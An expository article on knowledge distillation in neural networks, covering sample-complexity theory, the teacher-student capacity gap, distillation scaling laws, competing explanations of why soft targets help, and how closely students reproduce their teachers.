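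A rough calculation suggests why convolution matters. A layer with 128 filters, each covering a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, has 3,456 weights. An ordinary layer can compute the same outputs for a CIFAR-10 image, but it needs a separate weight for every pair of input and output, or about 400 million weights, far more than any of these students had. A small network without convolution might still be accurate by computing a quite different function, but Urban and colleagues thought this very unlikely with 100 million parameters or fewer.

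### Small networks inside large ones

In a 2019 paper on what they called the lottery ticket hypothesis, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin gave separate evidence that small networks can learn more than ordinary training suggests. They trained a network, removed the connections with the smallest weights, reset the remaining connections to their values from before training, and trained the resulting sparse network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some sparse networks with a fifth or less of the original connections matched the full network's accuracy. They did worse when the same connections were given new random starting values.

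So some small networks can learn the task from labels if they start from the right weights. But Frankle and Carbin had to train the large network first to find which connections to keep. They compared the networks' accuracy, which doesn't establish that the sparse network reproduces the large one's outputs. The sparse networks also keep the original's layers, so they aren't evidence that a shallow network could replace a deep one.

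### How many examples does copying need?

In a 2019 analysis of linear models, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that distillation on a small dataset can give a much lower error than learning from the same amount of labelled data. Boix-Adserà attributes this advantage to how the optimiser interacts with the geometry of the data.

For example, suppose a teacher with two classes, "yes" and "no", computes a single logit, 2x₁ + x₂. On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), its probabilities of "yes" are about 0.88 and 0.73. Converting these back to logits gives 2 and 1, so the two soft targets determine both weights exactly. The hard targets are both "yes", which any pair of positive weights would fit.

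When there are fewer inputs than weights, what the student learns depends on which directions the inputs cover. Each training step changes the student's weights by a multiple of the input, because the gradient for an example is (q − p)x, where q and p are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. A student that starts with both weights at zero and trains only on the input (1, 1) therefore keeps them equal. The teacher's logit for this input is 3, so the student ends up with weights of 1.5 and 1.5. It has learned only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the direction of its data. On the input (1, −1), the teacher's logit is 1 but the student's is 0. If the training inputs cover every direction, the student recovers the teacher completely.

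This argument assumes that the student can represent the teacher exactly, and that both are linear. Boix-Adserà's theory covers far more kinds of model. He defines PAC-distillation by analogy with PAC-learning, a standard theory of how many examples an algorithm needs to be "probably approximately correct". The set-up is as follows:

- f is a known source model from a class F, such as large neural networks.
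- The examples x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from an unknown distribution D.
- The task is to find a model g in a target class G, such as small networks, with a low probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) for a new x from D.

A PAC-learning algorithm has only the examples and their labels, while a PAC-distillation algorithm also has the source model, including its weights. Ordinary distillation uses only the source model's outputs.

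Boix-Adserà calls distillation from F to G perfect if, for every source model, enough examples make the error as small as desired. He proves that whenever this is possible, and the classes are finite or countable, the number of examples needed for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ is of order

log(1/δ) / ε

He also proves that no lower-order bound is possible in general. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the expression is about 300, though the exact requirement may be a constant multiple of this. A sample of 300 random examples has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from a region that makes up 1 per cent of the distribution.

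The sizes of the two classes don't appear in this bound. A standard bound for learning from labels has an additional term, the logarithm of the number of candidate models. For a student with a million 32-bit parameters, this term raises the bound at ε = 0.01 to about 2.2 billion examples. Access to the source model can reduce the number of examples needed, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because real networks often learn from far fewer than 2.2 billion.

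The theorem guarantees that a few hundred examples contain enough information to choose a good g, but it gives no efficient way to find one, and the search might take longer than training a model from scratch. The theorem also applies only when perfect distillation is possible, meaning that G contains a sufficiently close copy. Otherwise, the goal is to do about as well as the best model in G, and Boix-Adserà points out that in some such cases no finite number of examples is enough.

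### The capacity gap

When a student is too small to copy its teacher exactly, improving the teacher beyond a certain point often makes the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes two early remedies. Jang Hyun Cho and Bharath Hariharan (2019) found that stopping the teacher's training early reduces the gap. Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) used networks of intermediate size, called teacher assistants, each of which learned from a larger network and then taught a smaller one.

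Researchers still use teacher assistants. *BRIDGE* (2025) put an assistant with 7 billion parameters between GPT-4 and students with 350 to 560 million. On multiple-choice questions about law, one student's score rose from 25.7 to 33.6 per cent (guessing among four options would score 25). On another benchmark, which was used to compare assistants of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the benefit levelled off at about 7 billion.

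Early stopping helps without changing the teacher's size, which suggests that the gap doesn't depend only on size. Busbridge and colleagues studied this in a much larger experiment on language models.

### A scaling law for distillation

The teachers and students had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, at a temperature of 1. They were evaluated by cross-entropy with the actual next token in held-out text, which does not directly measure how closely a student matches its teacher.

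For ordinary training, the cross-entropy follows a formula with N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the error that no model can avoid, and the rest of the loss shrinks as the model or the dataset grows. With the fitted constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and about 2.0 for one with 7.75 billion parameters trained on 155 billion tokens.

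The distillation law predicts the student's loss Lₛ from the teacher's loss Lₜ, the student's size Nₛ and the number of tokens Dₛ on which it trains:

Lₛ = Lₜ + G

G = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/Nₛ^α′ + B′/Dₛ^β′)^γ′

L₀ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other letters are positive constants. The terms work as follows:

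- **Lₜ** is the loss of a student that copies the teacher perfectly.
- **G** is the amount by which the student falls short of that.
- **The last factor of G** shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens. With unlimited amounts of both, G disappears.
- **Lₜ^(−c₀)** grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.
- **The factor in square brackets** compares the teacher with the student. It is close to 1 if the teacher is much better than the student would be without help, and very small if the teacher is much worse. A capable student can therefore copy a weak teacher almost exactly.

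The capacity gap arises because improving a strong teacher lowers Lₜ but raises G. When the teacher is strong enough for the bracketed factor to be about 1, lowering its loss by a small amount lowers the first term by the same amount and raises G by about c₀G/Lₜ times that amount. Further improving the teacher therefore makes the student worse once G exceeds Lₜ/c₀. A small or briefly trained student has a large G, so it reaches this point with a weaker teacher.

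Busbridge and colleagues fitted the law to 697 distillation runs. Its predictions were within about 1 per cent of the measured losses, even when extrapolated from weaker students to stronger ones. However, G is always positive, so the law can't describe a student that beats its teacher. The researchers observed such students when the teacher was small and the student larger. With enough further training, these students' losses rose back towards the teacher's, as the law predicts for a student that can copy its teacher completely.

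The teacher's size and training data enter the formula only through Lₜ. To test this, Busbridge and colleagues kept the student fixed and varied the teacher, trading size against training tokens at four levels of total computation. For each student, plotting its loss against the teacher's gave a single smooth curve. A small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a large one trained briefly to the same loss.

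### Learning capacity

Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the capacity gap as a gap in learning capacity, which includes both the functions a network can represent and how well training finds them. In the law, the bracketed factor depends on the ratio of Lₜ to L₀. A teacher can widen the gap by being larger or by training on more data, and a student can narrow it in the same two ways.

They use a simplified mathematical model to explain how a better teacher can do harm. The target is a sum of basis functions, which are simple building blocks such as waves of different frequencies. The teacher and the student can each use only the first few, and each has a limit on the total size of its coefficients. In this example (with invented numbers), the target uses three functions with a coefficient of 1 each. The student can use only the first two. For both models, the squares of the coefficients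 can add up to at most 1.

| Functions available to the teacher | Teacher's coefficients | Teacher's error | Student's coefficients | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.41 | 1, 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 1.08 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.58, 0.58 | 1.17 |

The third function makes the teacher better but takes up part of its limited total, so the teacher's first two coefficients shrink. The student copies these smaller values and cannot use the third function. This explanation depends on the limit, because a teacher without one would give each function its correct coefficient, and adding a third function would not harm the student.

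Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks on an artificial task. Each input contained a row of digits and a pointer to one of them. If that digit was 0, the answer was its position. Otherwise, the network had to find the matching digit elsewhere in the row. As the teacher got wider, the student improved and then got worse. Giving a teacher of fixed width more training data had a similar effect, so a capacity gap doesn't require a difference in size. They say the pattern appears only if the task includes both easy cases and cases that are hard for the student.

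### When is distillation worth the cost?

Ba and Caruana's shallow networks did much better with a teacher than with labels. Busbridge and colleagues found that in language models this kind of advantage disappears with enough data. Distillation doesn't change which functions a student can represent, so with unlimited training text, ordinary training and distillation from the best possible teacher lead to the same loss. Distillation from any other teacher leads to a higher loss. The two results are compatible, because Ba and Caruana's networks saw the same 1.1 million frames repeatedly, while the language models mostly saw new text.

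Distillation can get a student to a given loss with less computation than ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that it does so if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which is higher for larger students, and the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or training more students. If someone needs only one student and has no teacher, training the student directly is more efficient.

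Even an existing teacher adds computation, because it has to process every token the student trains on. Training a network takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, so a teacher three times the student's size roughly doubles the computation per training token. On a fixed compute budget, the student can then train on only about half as many tokens. A smaller, weaker teacher can therefore be the better choice even without a capacity gap.

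### Tests of the law in 2026

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the law comes from one family of models trained on ordinary text, and that it predicts loss on held-out data rather than how closely the student matches the teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that as students got wider, their agreement with the teacher's mistakes grew much faster than their agreement with its correct answers, which loss alone would not show.

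Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, independently tested whether the teacher's loss is all that matters, without refitting the law. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and used each to train a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for three teachers trained on 300 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. The gains are relative to the same student trained without a teacher.

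| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's perplexity | Gain on similar text | Gain on other kinds of text | Gain on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 8.3 | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 6.8 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The results support the law on text like the training data, which is all it covers. When the student learned mainly from the teacher's outputs, teachers of all sizes followed a single curve, and the teacher's loss was enough to predict the student's gain. This pattern failed on other kinds of text and on benchmarks, where smaller teachers often did better than larger ones that had a lower loss. The benchmark results are noisy, so the exact order of the teachers on them is uncertain.

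Lu and Liu also found signs of a capacity gap with the teacher's size held constant. The benchmark gain from the 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 4.3 per cent, when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, and fell to 2.8 per cent at 300 billion. This fits Busbridge and colleagues' view that more training can make a teacher too hard for a student to copy.

The amount of data available to the student matters for image classifiers as well. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) randomly removed 90 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-100. A student distilled from a narrow teacher then reached 63.7 per cent accuracy, while one distilled from a teacher eight times as wide reached 47.3 per cent, even with the best temperature for each. Results are less consistent when students learn from a language model's written reasoning, where *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought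 Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found a capacity gap on some tasks but not others.

In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied students that write their own solutions to mathematics problems while a teacher scores each token. They paired students and teachers of five sizes each, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers helped only up to about the size of the student. The smallest student reached 40.8 per cent accuracy with a teacher of 3 billion parameters, 39.0 per cent with 7 billion and 37.7 per cent with 14 billion.

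Bao and colleagues also fitted their own law, in which the smaller of two teachers with the same score produces the better student. This differs from Busbridge and colleagues' finding, but they also used a different training method and a different measure of success, the share of problems solved. Their evidence is also thinner. They ran each pair of teacher and student only once, and in their main experiment the larger teachers always had higher scores, so they could separate the effects of size and score only by adding a few extra runs with weaker teachers.

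Those extra runs came from a test of intermediate teachers in the opposite direction, from small models to large ones. Bao and colleagues used a small expert to train a somewhat larger model, which then trained a still larger one. Although the intermediate teachers scored higher than the small expert, every chain produced a worse final student than distilling directly from the small expert did.

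## Do the gains come from dark knowledge or from something else?

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture and size as its teacher, but it often ends up more accurate. This gain can't come from a larger teacher, or from extra data if both networks train on the same examples.

Hinton and colleagues attributed the gains to the similarities between classes in the teacher's outputs. But compared with hard targets, soft targets also lower the student's confidence, change how much each example counts in training, and may smooth out noise in the labels. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by altering the teacher's outputs and measuring how much of the gain remains.

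### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (*Born-Again Neural Networks*, 2018) trained a network on labelled images, then trained a second network with the same architecture and new random starting weights to match the first one's output probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the students of four DenseNets (a type of convolutional network) had error rates 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than their teachers'. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where two of the four students did slightly worse than their teachers.

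The gains may arise because the teacher's confidence acts as a weight on each example. The gradient for the correct class's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. This is almost the same as with a hard target if the teacher is confident, and closer to zero if it isn't. Distillation might therefore work by reducing the influence of ambiguous or mislabelled images.

To test this, Furlanello's group trained some students on hard targets and weighted each image by the teacher's highest probability. It trained others on the teacher's outputs, but randomly shuffled every probability except the highest, so the outputs might rate a BMW as more likely to be a carrot than a garbage truck. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100.

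| DenseNet version | Teacher | Full distillation | Shuffled wrong answers | Confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| 80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| 80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

On average, 38 per cent of the gain remained after the shuffle, and 11 per cent remained when only the teacher's confidence was kept. Furlanello and colleagues write that confidence weighting helped three of the four networks, but their figures show an improvement in only two. The individual results are also quite noisy. When they repeated full distillation on the first network from a different random start, the error rate was 17.61 per cent instead of 16.95, a difference larger than the gain from either altered version.

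Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, ran both tests on CIFAR-10 with smaller networks and averaged five runs of each. A student with eight convolutional layers reached 86.86 per cent accuracy with labels, 88.48 with full distillation and 87.73 with shuffled wrong answers. With shuffling, this student kept slightly more than half of the gain from full distillation, and a student with six layers kept about four-fifths.

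They also checked the weighting explanation. Weighting images by the teacher's confidence raised the two students' accuracy by 0.17 and 0.47 points. Giving each image the weight of another, randomly chosen image raised it by 0.55 and 0.56 points. If the benefit came from the teacher's confidence on particular images, this swap should have removed it. Uneven weights may help a little for some other reason, but the teacher's confidence doesn't seem to be an important part of distillation.

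The result with shuffled outputs is harder to dismiss, because students still learned more from these outputs than from hard targets, even though the outputs contain no information about which classes are alike.

### Label smoothing

Shuffled soft targets resemble label smoothing, a common technique that Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2016. It takes a little probability from the correct class and divides it evenly among all N classes:

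y′ᵢ = (1 − α) yᵢ + α/N

Here y is the hard target and α sets the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01. Smoothing acts as a regulariser because the network can no longer lower its loss by pushing the probability of the correct class ever closer to 1.

Distillation with a mixture of hard and soft targets has the same form. At a temperature of 1, the two cross-entropies add up to a single cross-entropy with the target

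ỹᵢ = (1 − α) yᵢ + α pᵢ

where p is the teacher's distribution. Label smoothing is therefore equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argued from this likeness that regularisation is at least as important as the similarities between classes.

Their most direct evidence comes from a teacher they designed by hand. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the other classes, and a temperature of 20 or more then softens these probabilities. With 100 classes, this amounts to training the student towards a gap of about 9.2 between the correct logit and every other logit. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-100 for three image classifiers.

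| Network | Labels only | Label smoothing | Hand-designed teacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 69.32% | 70.88% | 71.05% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34% | 70.83% | 72.09% | 72.05% |
| ResNet18 | 75.87% | 77.26% | 77.36% | 77.19% |

The hand-designed teacher did about as well as a real one, although its outputs contain no information beyond the correct label. Ordinary label smoothing did clearly worse on the two smaller networks, so the form of regularisation also matters.

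Yuan's group also used very weak teachers. After a single pass through the training data, a ResNet18 was only 15.48 per cent accurate, but it still raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 for a fully trained ResNet18. MobileNetV2, used as the teacher, raised ResNet18's accuracy from 75.87 to 77.28 per cent. These results are weaker evidence against dark knowledge than they appear. Guessing among 100 classes gives an accuracy of 1 per cent, so the barely trained teacher had already learned a good deal. It may well have learned that maples look like oaks before it could tell the two apart.

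### Smoothed teachers

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that a teacher trained with label smoothing is less useful for distillation than one trained without it. If soft targets helped only by lowering the student's confidence, the two teachers should be equally useful. They repeated Hinton and colleagues' MNIST experiment, in which the teacher had an error rate of 0.67 per cent and its student 0.74 per cent. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59 per cent, but its student had a higher one, 0.91 per cent.

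Those two teachers differed in dropout as well as smoothing. A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, varied only how much label smoothing the teacher was trained with. Smoothing made the teacher more accurate, but students taught by a teacher trained with smoothing did no better than students trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse. Students of a teacher trained on hard targets beat those trained directly with label smoothing at every temperature tested.

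The explanation lies in the teacher's last hidden layer. Training on hard targets leaves the images of a class spread out in this layer, so one dog can be closer to the cats than another dog is. Label smoothing rewards the network for treating all wrong classes as equally likely, which pulls the images of each class into a tight cluster at equal distances from the other classes. This largely removes the differences between individual dogs.

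Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the teacher's outputs reveal about individual images. Using 600 training images of aeroplanes and dogs, they measured how much information the gap between the two logits carries about which image the network received. For the network trained with label smoothing, this fell during training to slightly more than one bit. One bit is just enough to tell an aeroplane from a dog, so the logits then contained almost no information beyond the hard label.

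So similarities between classes can help a student in a way that smoothing can't. This is consistent with the results from the hand-designed teacher, because a student may benefit from both similarities and regularisation, in proportions that depend on the networks and the dataset.

Lu and Liu found that distillation helps language models most on tokens that are hard to predict. They calculated from a formula that label smoothing should help most on easy tokens, where models tend to be overconfident. They say this difference definitively refutes the idea that distillation is a form of label smoothing. However, they did not measure the benefit of smoothing, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

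### Better estimates of the labels

Even a correct hard label can mislead, because it is a single random draw from the true probabilities of each class given the input. In a 2021 paper, Aditya Menon and colleagues argued that a good teacher's probabilities approximate these true probabilities, which makes them a less noisy target than the hard label.

Suppose that 70 per cent of blurred pictures of a certain kind show cats and the rest show dogs. A student that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 is exactly right. With hard targets, its loss is 0.36 when the label is "cat" and 1.20 when it is "dog", which averages 0.61. With a soft target of 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is 0.61 every time. The average is the same, but the variance falls from 0.15 to zero. The reduction matters most in small datasets. With only five such pictures, there is a 16 per cent chance that most of the labels are "dog".

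In general, the variance of the loss has two parts:

Var(loss) = Var(E[loss | x]) + E[Var(loss | x)]

The first part comes from differences between inputs, and the second from randomness in the labels for a given input. Training on the true class probabilities removes the second part.

A real teacher only estimates these probabilities, so its outputs contain errors. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 in the example, its squared error is 0.01 however many pictures there are. The share of "cat" among n hard labels has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, so the labels give a better estimate than the teacher only when there are more than 21 pictures. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) bounds the student's error in terms of the mean squared difference between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones.

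*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that the account doesn't explain why a lower-variance loss should make the student more accurate, and that it drops the temperature from the student's softmax without justification.

A further difficulty is that label smoothing makes teachers less useful even though it appears to improve their probability estimates. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.150 to 0.024. One explanation is that this gap is averaged over many images, so it can shrink while the network loses information a student needs about how individual images differ.

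### Faster training or a better result?

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) develops the variance argument into a theory of training speed. It covers generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed function. The student is smaller than the teacher because it receives only some of the teacher's inputs.

They proved that hard and soft targets eventually lead the student to the same weights, but that the soft targets cause less random movement on the way. In the example of the blurred pictures, the student at its best weights has a gradient of −0.3 times the input when the label is "cat" and 0.7 times the input when it is "dog", so hard labels keep pushing it back and forth. With the teacher's 0.7 as the target, the gradient is zero. If C and C′ are the average squared gradients (as matrices) for hard and soft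 targets, then

C − C′ ⪰ E[Var(y | x) vvᵀ]

where v is the student's part of the input x, and ⪰ means that the difference is at least this large in every direction. The advantage grows with the randomness of the labels and disappears if the input determines the label.

Xie and colleagues conclude that distillation makes training more efficient without improving the final model, and they report that experiments on real data, including a small language model, agree with the theory. This fits Busbridge and colleagues' finding that students gain no lasting advantage from a teacher when training text is unlimited. The theory doesn't explain born-again networks, which train on the same images as their teachers and still outperform them. The proof assumes a single best set of weights, whereas training a deep network can lead to many different sets.

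### Multiple views

The solution a network reaches in training depends partly on its random starting weights. In 2020, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used this to explain why ensembles work and why a single student can learn from them. Their theory assumes that the data are "multi-view", meaning that several features can identify the same class. A car, for instance, may be recognisable by its wheels, windows or headlights.

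According to the theory, once a network has learned to recognise most cars by their wheels, it learns little about headlights and instead memorises the few training images in which the wheels are hidden. A network with a different random start may learn headlights instead, so an ensemble covers more features than any of its members.

The ensemble's small probabilities can then pass these features on to the student. Suppose the headlights in a picture of a car look a bit like a cat's eyes. An ensemble that uses eyes to recognise cats gives the picture a small probability of being a cat, and the student has to detect the eye-like shape to match that probability. In this account, dark knowledge is useful because it makes the student learn features that it would otherwise miss. Self-distillation works like a small ensemble, since the student combines the features it would learn from its own random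 starting weights with those of its teacher.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the role of random starts by comparing two ways of combining several networks. Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks improved accuracy, but training the average as one large model did not, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the ensemble's gain. This result supports their account of ensembles, but it doesn't show that a distilled student acquires the missing features.

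Furlanello's group found that a student doesn't learn everything useful its teacher has learned. They trained three generations of the smallest DenseNet, each on the outputs of the one before. The best generation had an error rate of 16.59 per cent, and averaging the outputs of all three reduced the error to 15.68 per cent. If the last student had learned all of its predecessors' useful features, averaging should have helped little.

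### Repeated regularisation

In 2020, Hossein Mobahi, Mehrdad Farajtabar and Peter Bartlett proposed a different explanation of self-distillation that requires neither similar classes nor multiple features. They analysed a model that fits a function to numerical targets with a penalty for complexity. Such a model never fits its targets exactly, and training a second model on the first one's outputs simplifies the function again.

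A version with a fixed penalty c shows how this works. The targets can be split into independent patterns, each with a strength d that reflects how easily the model can fit it. Each round of training multiplies a pattern by d/(d + c). If c is 1, a pattern with a strength of 9 keeps 90 per cent of its size in one round, and a pattern with a strength of 1 keeps half. After three rounds, 73 per cent of the strong pattern remains, but only 12.5 per cent of the weak one. If the weak pattern is mostly noise, the later model will be more accurate. After ten rounds, however, only 35 per cent of the strong pattern remains, and the model no longer fits the data well.

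The theory therefore predicts that a few generations help and that more do harm. The results for born-again networks only partly match this prediction. Over three generations, the smallest DenseNet's error rate fell from 17.61 to 17.22 and then to 16.59 per cent. The 90-60 version's error rate fell from 16.62 to 16.44 per cent, then rose to 16.72. With so few generations and so much variation between runs, these results can't confirm a turning point.

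### Varying the amount of data

Most of these experiments gave the student all of the teacher's training data, and the resulting gains were so small that many explanations could account for them. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues instead varied how much of that data the student received. For each amount, they trained identical students with either labels, smoothed labels or the outputs of a teacher that had the same architecture and had trained on the full dataset. The table shows their results for CIFAR-100.

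| Student's share of the data | Accuracy with labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44% | 0.48 | 9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36% | 0.38 | 25.46 |
| 20% | 53.21% | 0.48 | 16.72 |
| 40% | 65.66% | 0.60 | 8.75 |
| 100% | 74.42% | 0.47 | 2.12 |

Label smoothing added about half a percentage point throughout, while distillation added up to 25. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore reject the idea that distillation is just label smoothing. Their argument is convincing for small datasets, but in those cases the teacher was trained on many images that the student wasn't. The student learns about the missing data through the teacher, as in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment with 3 per cent of the recordings, and no regulariser could supply that information.

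The last row is the fairer test of self-distillation, but it is less decisive. The smoothing settings came from Yuan's group, who had reported a gain of 1.49 points with a hand-designed teacher for the same architecture, three times the gain in this experiment. Settings chosen for this training procedure might have narrowed the gap.

Other results from the study support the idea that the small probabilities are informative. When the researchers replaced the teacher's distribution with its top answer alone, the gains shrank, especially on small datasets. Raising the temperature increased the gains.

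The study also supports the trade-off between noisy labels and an imperfect teacher. Once a student had more data than its teacher had trained on, labels became better targets than the teacher's outputs. Separate experiments used teachers trained on a large general image collection, with only their final layer adapted to each new task. On a dataset of 8,144 pictures of cars, the teacher was only 55.0 per cent accurate, but it raised the student's accuracy from 70.2 to 73.8 per cent. On 75,750 pictures of food, the teacher was more accurate, at 70.8 per cent, but it lowered the student's accuracy from 81.8 to 75.1 per cent.

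Some evidence also supports the multi-view theory. The researchers compared how networks arrange the same inputs in their last hidden layer. In image classifiers, distilled students resembled the teacher more than label-trained students did, particularly when data were scarce. The distilled students also stayed more accurate after the researchers refitted the final layer on the full dataset, so the benefit must lie partly in the features. But the resemblance could be a result of higher accuracy rather than its cause. In language models, distilled students often resembled the teacher less than label-trained students did, even though distillation still helped.

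### Which account fits which results?

| Account | Results it predicts | Results it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities between classes | Shuffling the wrong answers removes part of the gain, and smoothed teachers are less useful | Gains from shuffled outputs and from a hand-designed teacher |
| Regularisation | Gains from shuffled outputs, weak teachers and a hand-designed teacher | Very large gains in small datasets, and the poor students of smoothed teachers |
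| Example weighting | Small gains from the teacher's confidence alone | Equal or larger gains from weights that belong to other images |
| Better label estimates | Large gains in small datasets, and losses when labels are plentiful | Gains from a hand-designed teacher, which is exactly as noisy as the labels |
| Multiple views | Gains from ensembles and from identical networks with new random starts | Gains from a hand-designed teacher, which has no features to pass on |
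| Repeated regularisation | Gains over a few generations of identical networks, then losses | The extra benefit of unshuffled wrong answers |

Several of these accounts can be true together. The similarities between classes are part of the class probabilities, so a teacher that estimates those probabilities well also provides dark knowledge. When the teacher and the student share their training data, regularisation could account for much of a gain of one or two points, but it can't account for a gain of 25 points, which requires a teacher that has learned something the student's own data don't contain.

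## How closely does the student reproduce the teacher?

Born-again networks learn to copy their teachers' outputs but often end up more accurate, so the copies can't be exact. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured how far students fall short of an exact copy and looked for the cause. They trained students on soft targets alone, so that true labels could not pull a student away from its teacher.

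### Measuring fidelity

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which the teacher and the student have the same top answer:

Agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[arg maxⱼ pⱼ(xᵢ) = arg maxⱼ qⱼ(xᵢ)]

Here p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the i-th of n test inputs. "Arg max" picks out the class with the highest probability, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Average predictive KL compares the full distributions:

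Average KL = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(p(xᵢ)‖q(xᵢ))

Top-answer agreement and KL divergence can rank the same predictions differently. In the earlier example of three cat pictures, the teacher and the student have the same top answer only for picture A, so agreement is one-third. The KL divergences for A, B and C are 0.33, 0.53 and 0.19, with an average of 0.35. The divergence is lower for C than for A, even though the models' top answers differ on C.

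Two accurate models agree whenever they are both right, so high agreement alone does not show that one has copied the other. If their accuracies are a and b, they agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs and at most 1 − |a − b|. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent. The 75 per cent model agrees with the best one on at least 70 per cent of inputs, and the 55 per cent model on at most 60 per cent, although neither has learned from it.

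They therefore compared each student with a control, a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. If the control agrees with the first teacher about as often as that teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general accuracy and not from copying that teacher.

### From digits to photographs

Stanton's group began with an easy case, in which the teacher and student were both LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They trained the teacher on only 200 MNIST digits, and it reached 84 to 86 per cent accuracy. Teachers trained on the full set would have been more than 99 per cent accurate, so high agreement between teacher and student would have meant little. They then trained the student on the teacher's outputs for all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to about 700,000 more handwritten characters.

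When trained on enough of these images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99 per cent of the test set and was no more accurate than the teacher. The teacher got about 15 per cent of the test set wrong, so the student must have reproduced more than nine-tenths of its mistakes. Distillation can therefore produce a nearly exact copy, at least of a small network on a simple task.

The results were quite different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. The teacher and student again had the same architecture, and the researchers added up to 50,000 synthetic images from a GAN to the transfer set. Agreement between teacher and student on the test set rose as they added images, but it stayed below 80 per cent.

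They also distilled an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks into one, and tried many ways of altering the training images. The highest agreement between student and teacher, about 86 per cent, came from mixup, which blends pairs of images, at a temperature of 4. Ordinary crops and mirror images at the same temperature gave 84.5 per cent. Students of a different ensemble often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so most of that agreement isn't evidence of copying.

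### Ruling out causes

Lack of capacity can't explain the mismatch when the student and teacher have the same architecture. Making the ensemble's students deeper raised agreement by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points.

The mismatch also does not seem specific to one architecture or dataset. Agreement was at most 85 per cent with VGG-16, an older type of convolutional network. The next table covers ImageNet, more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and IMDB, a set of film reviews that a different kind of network classified as positive or negative.

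| Dataset | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

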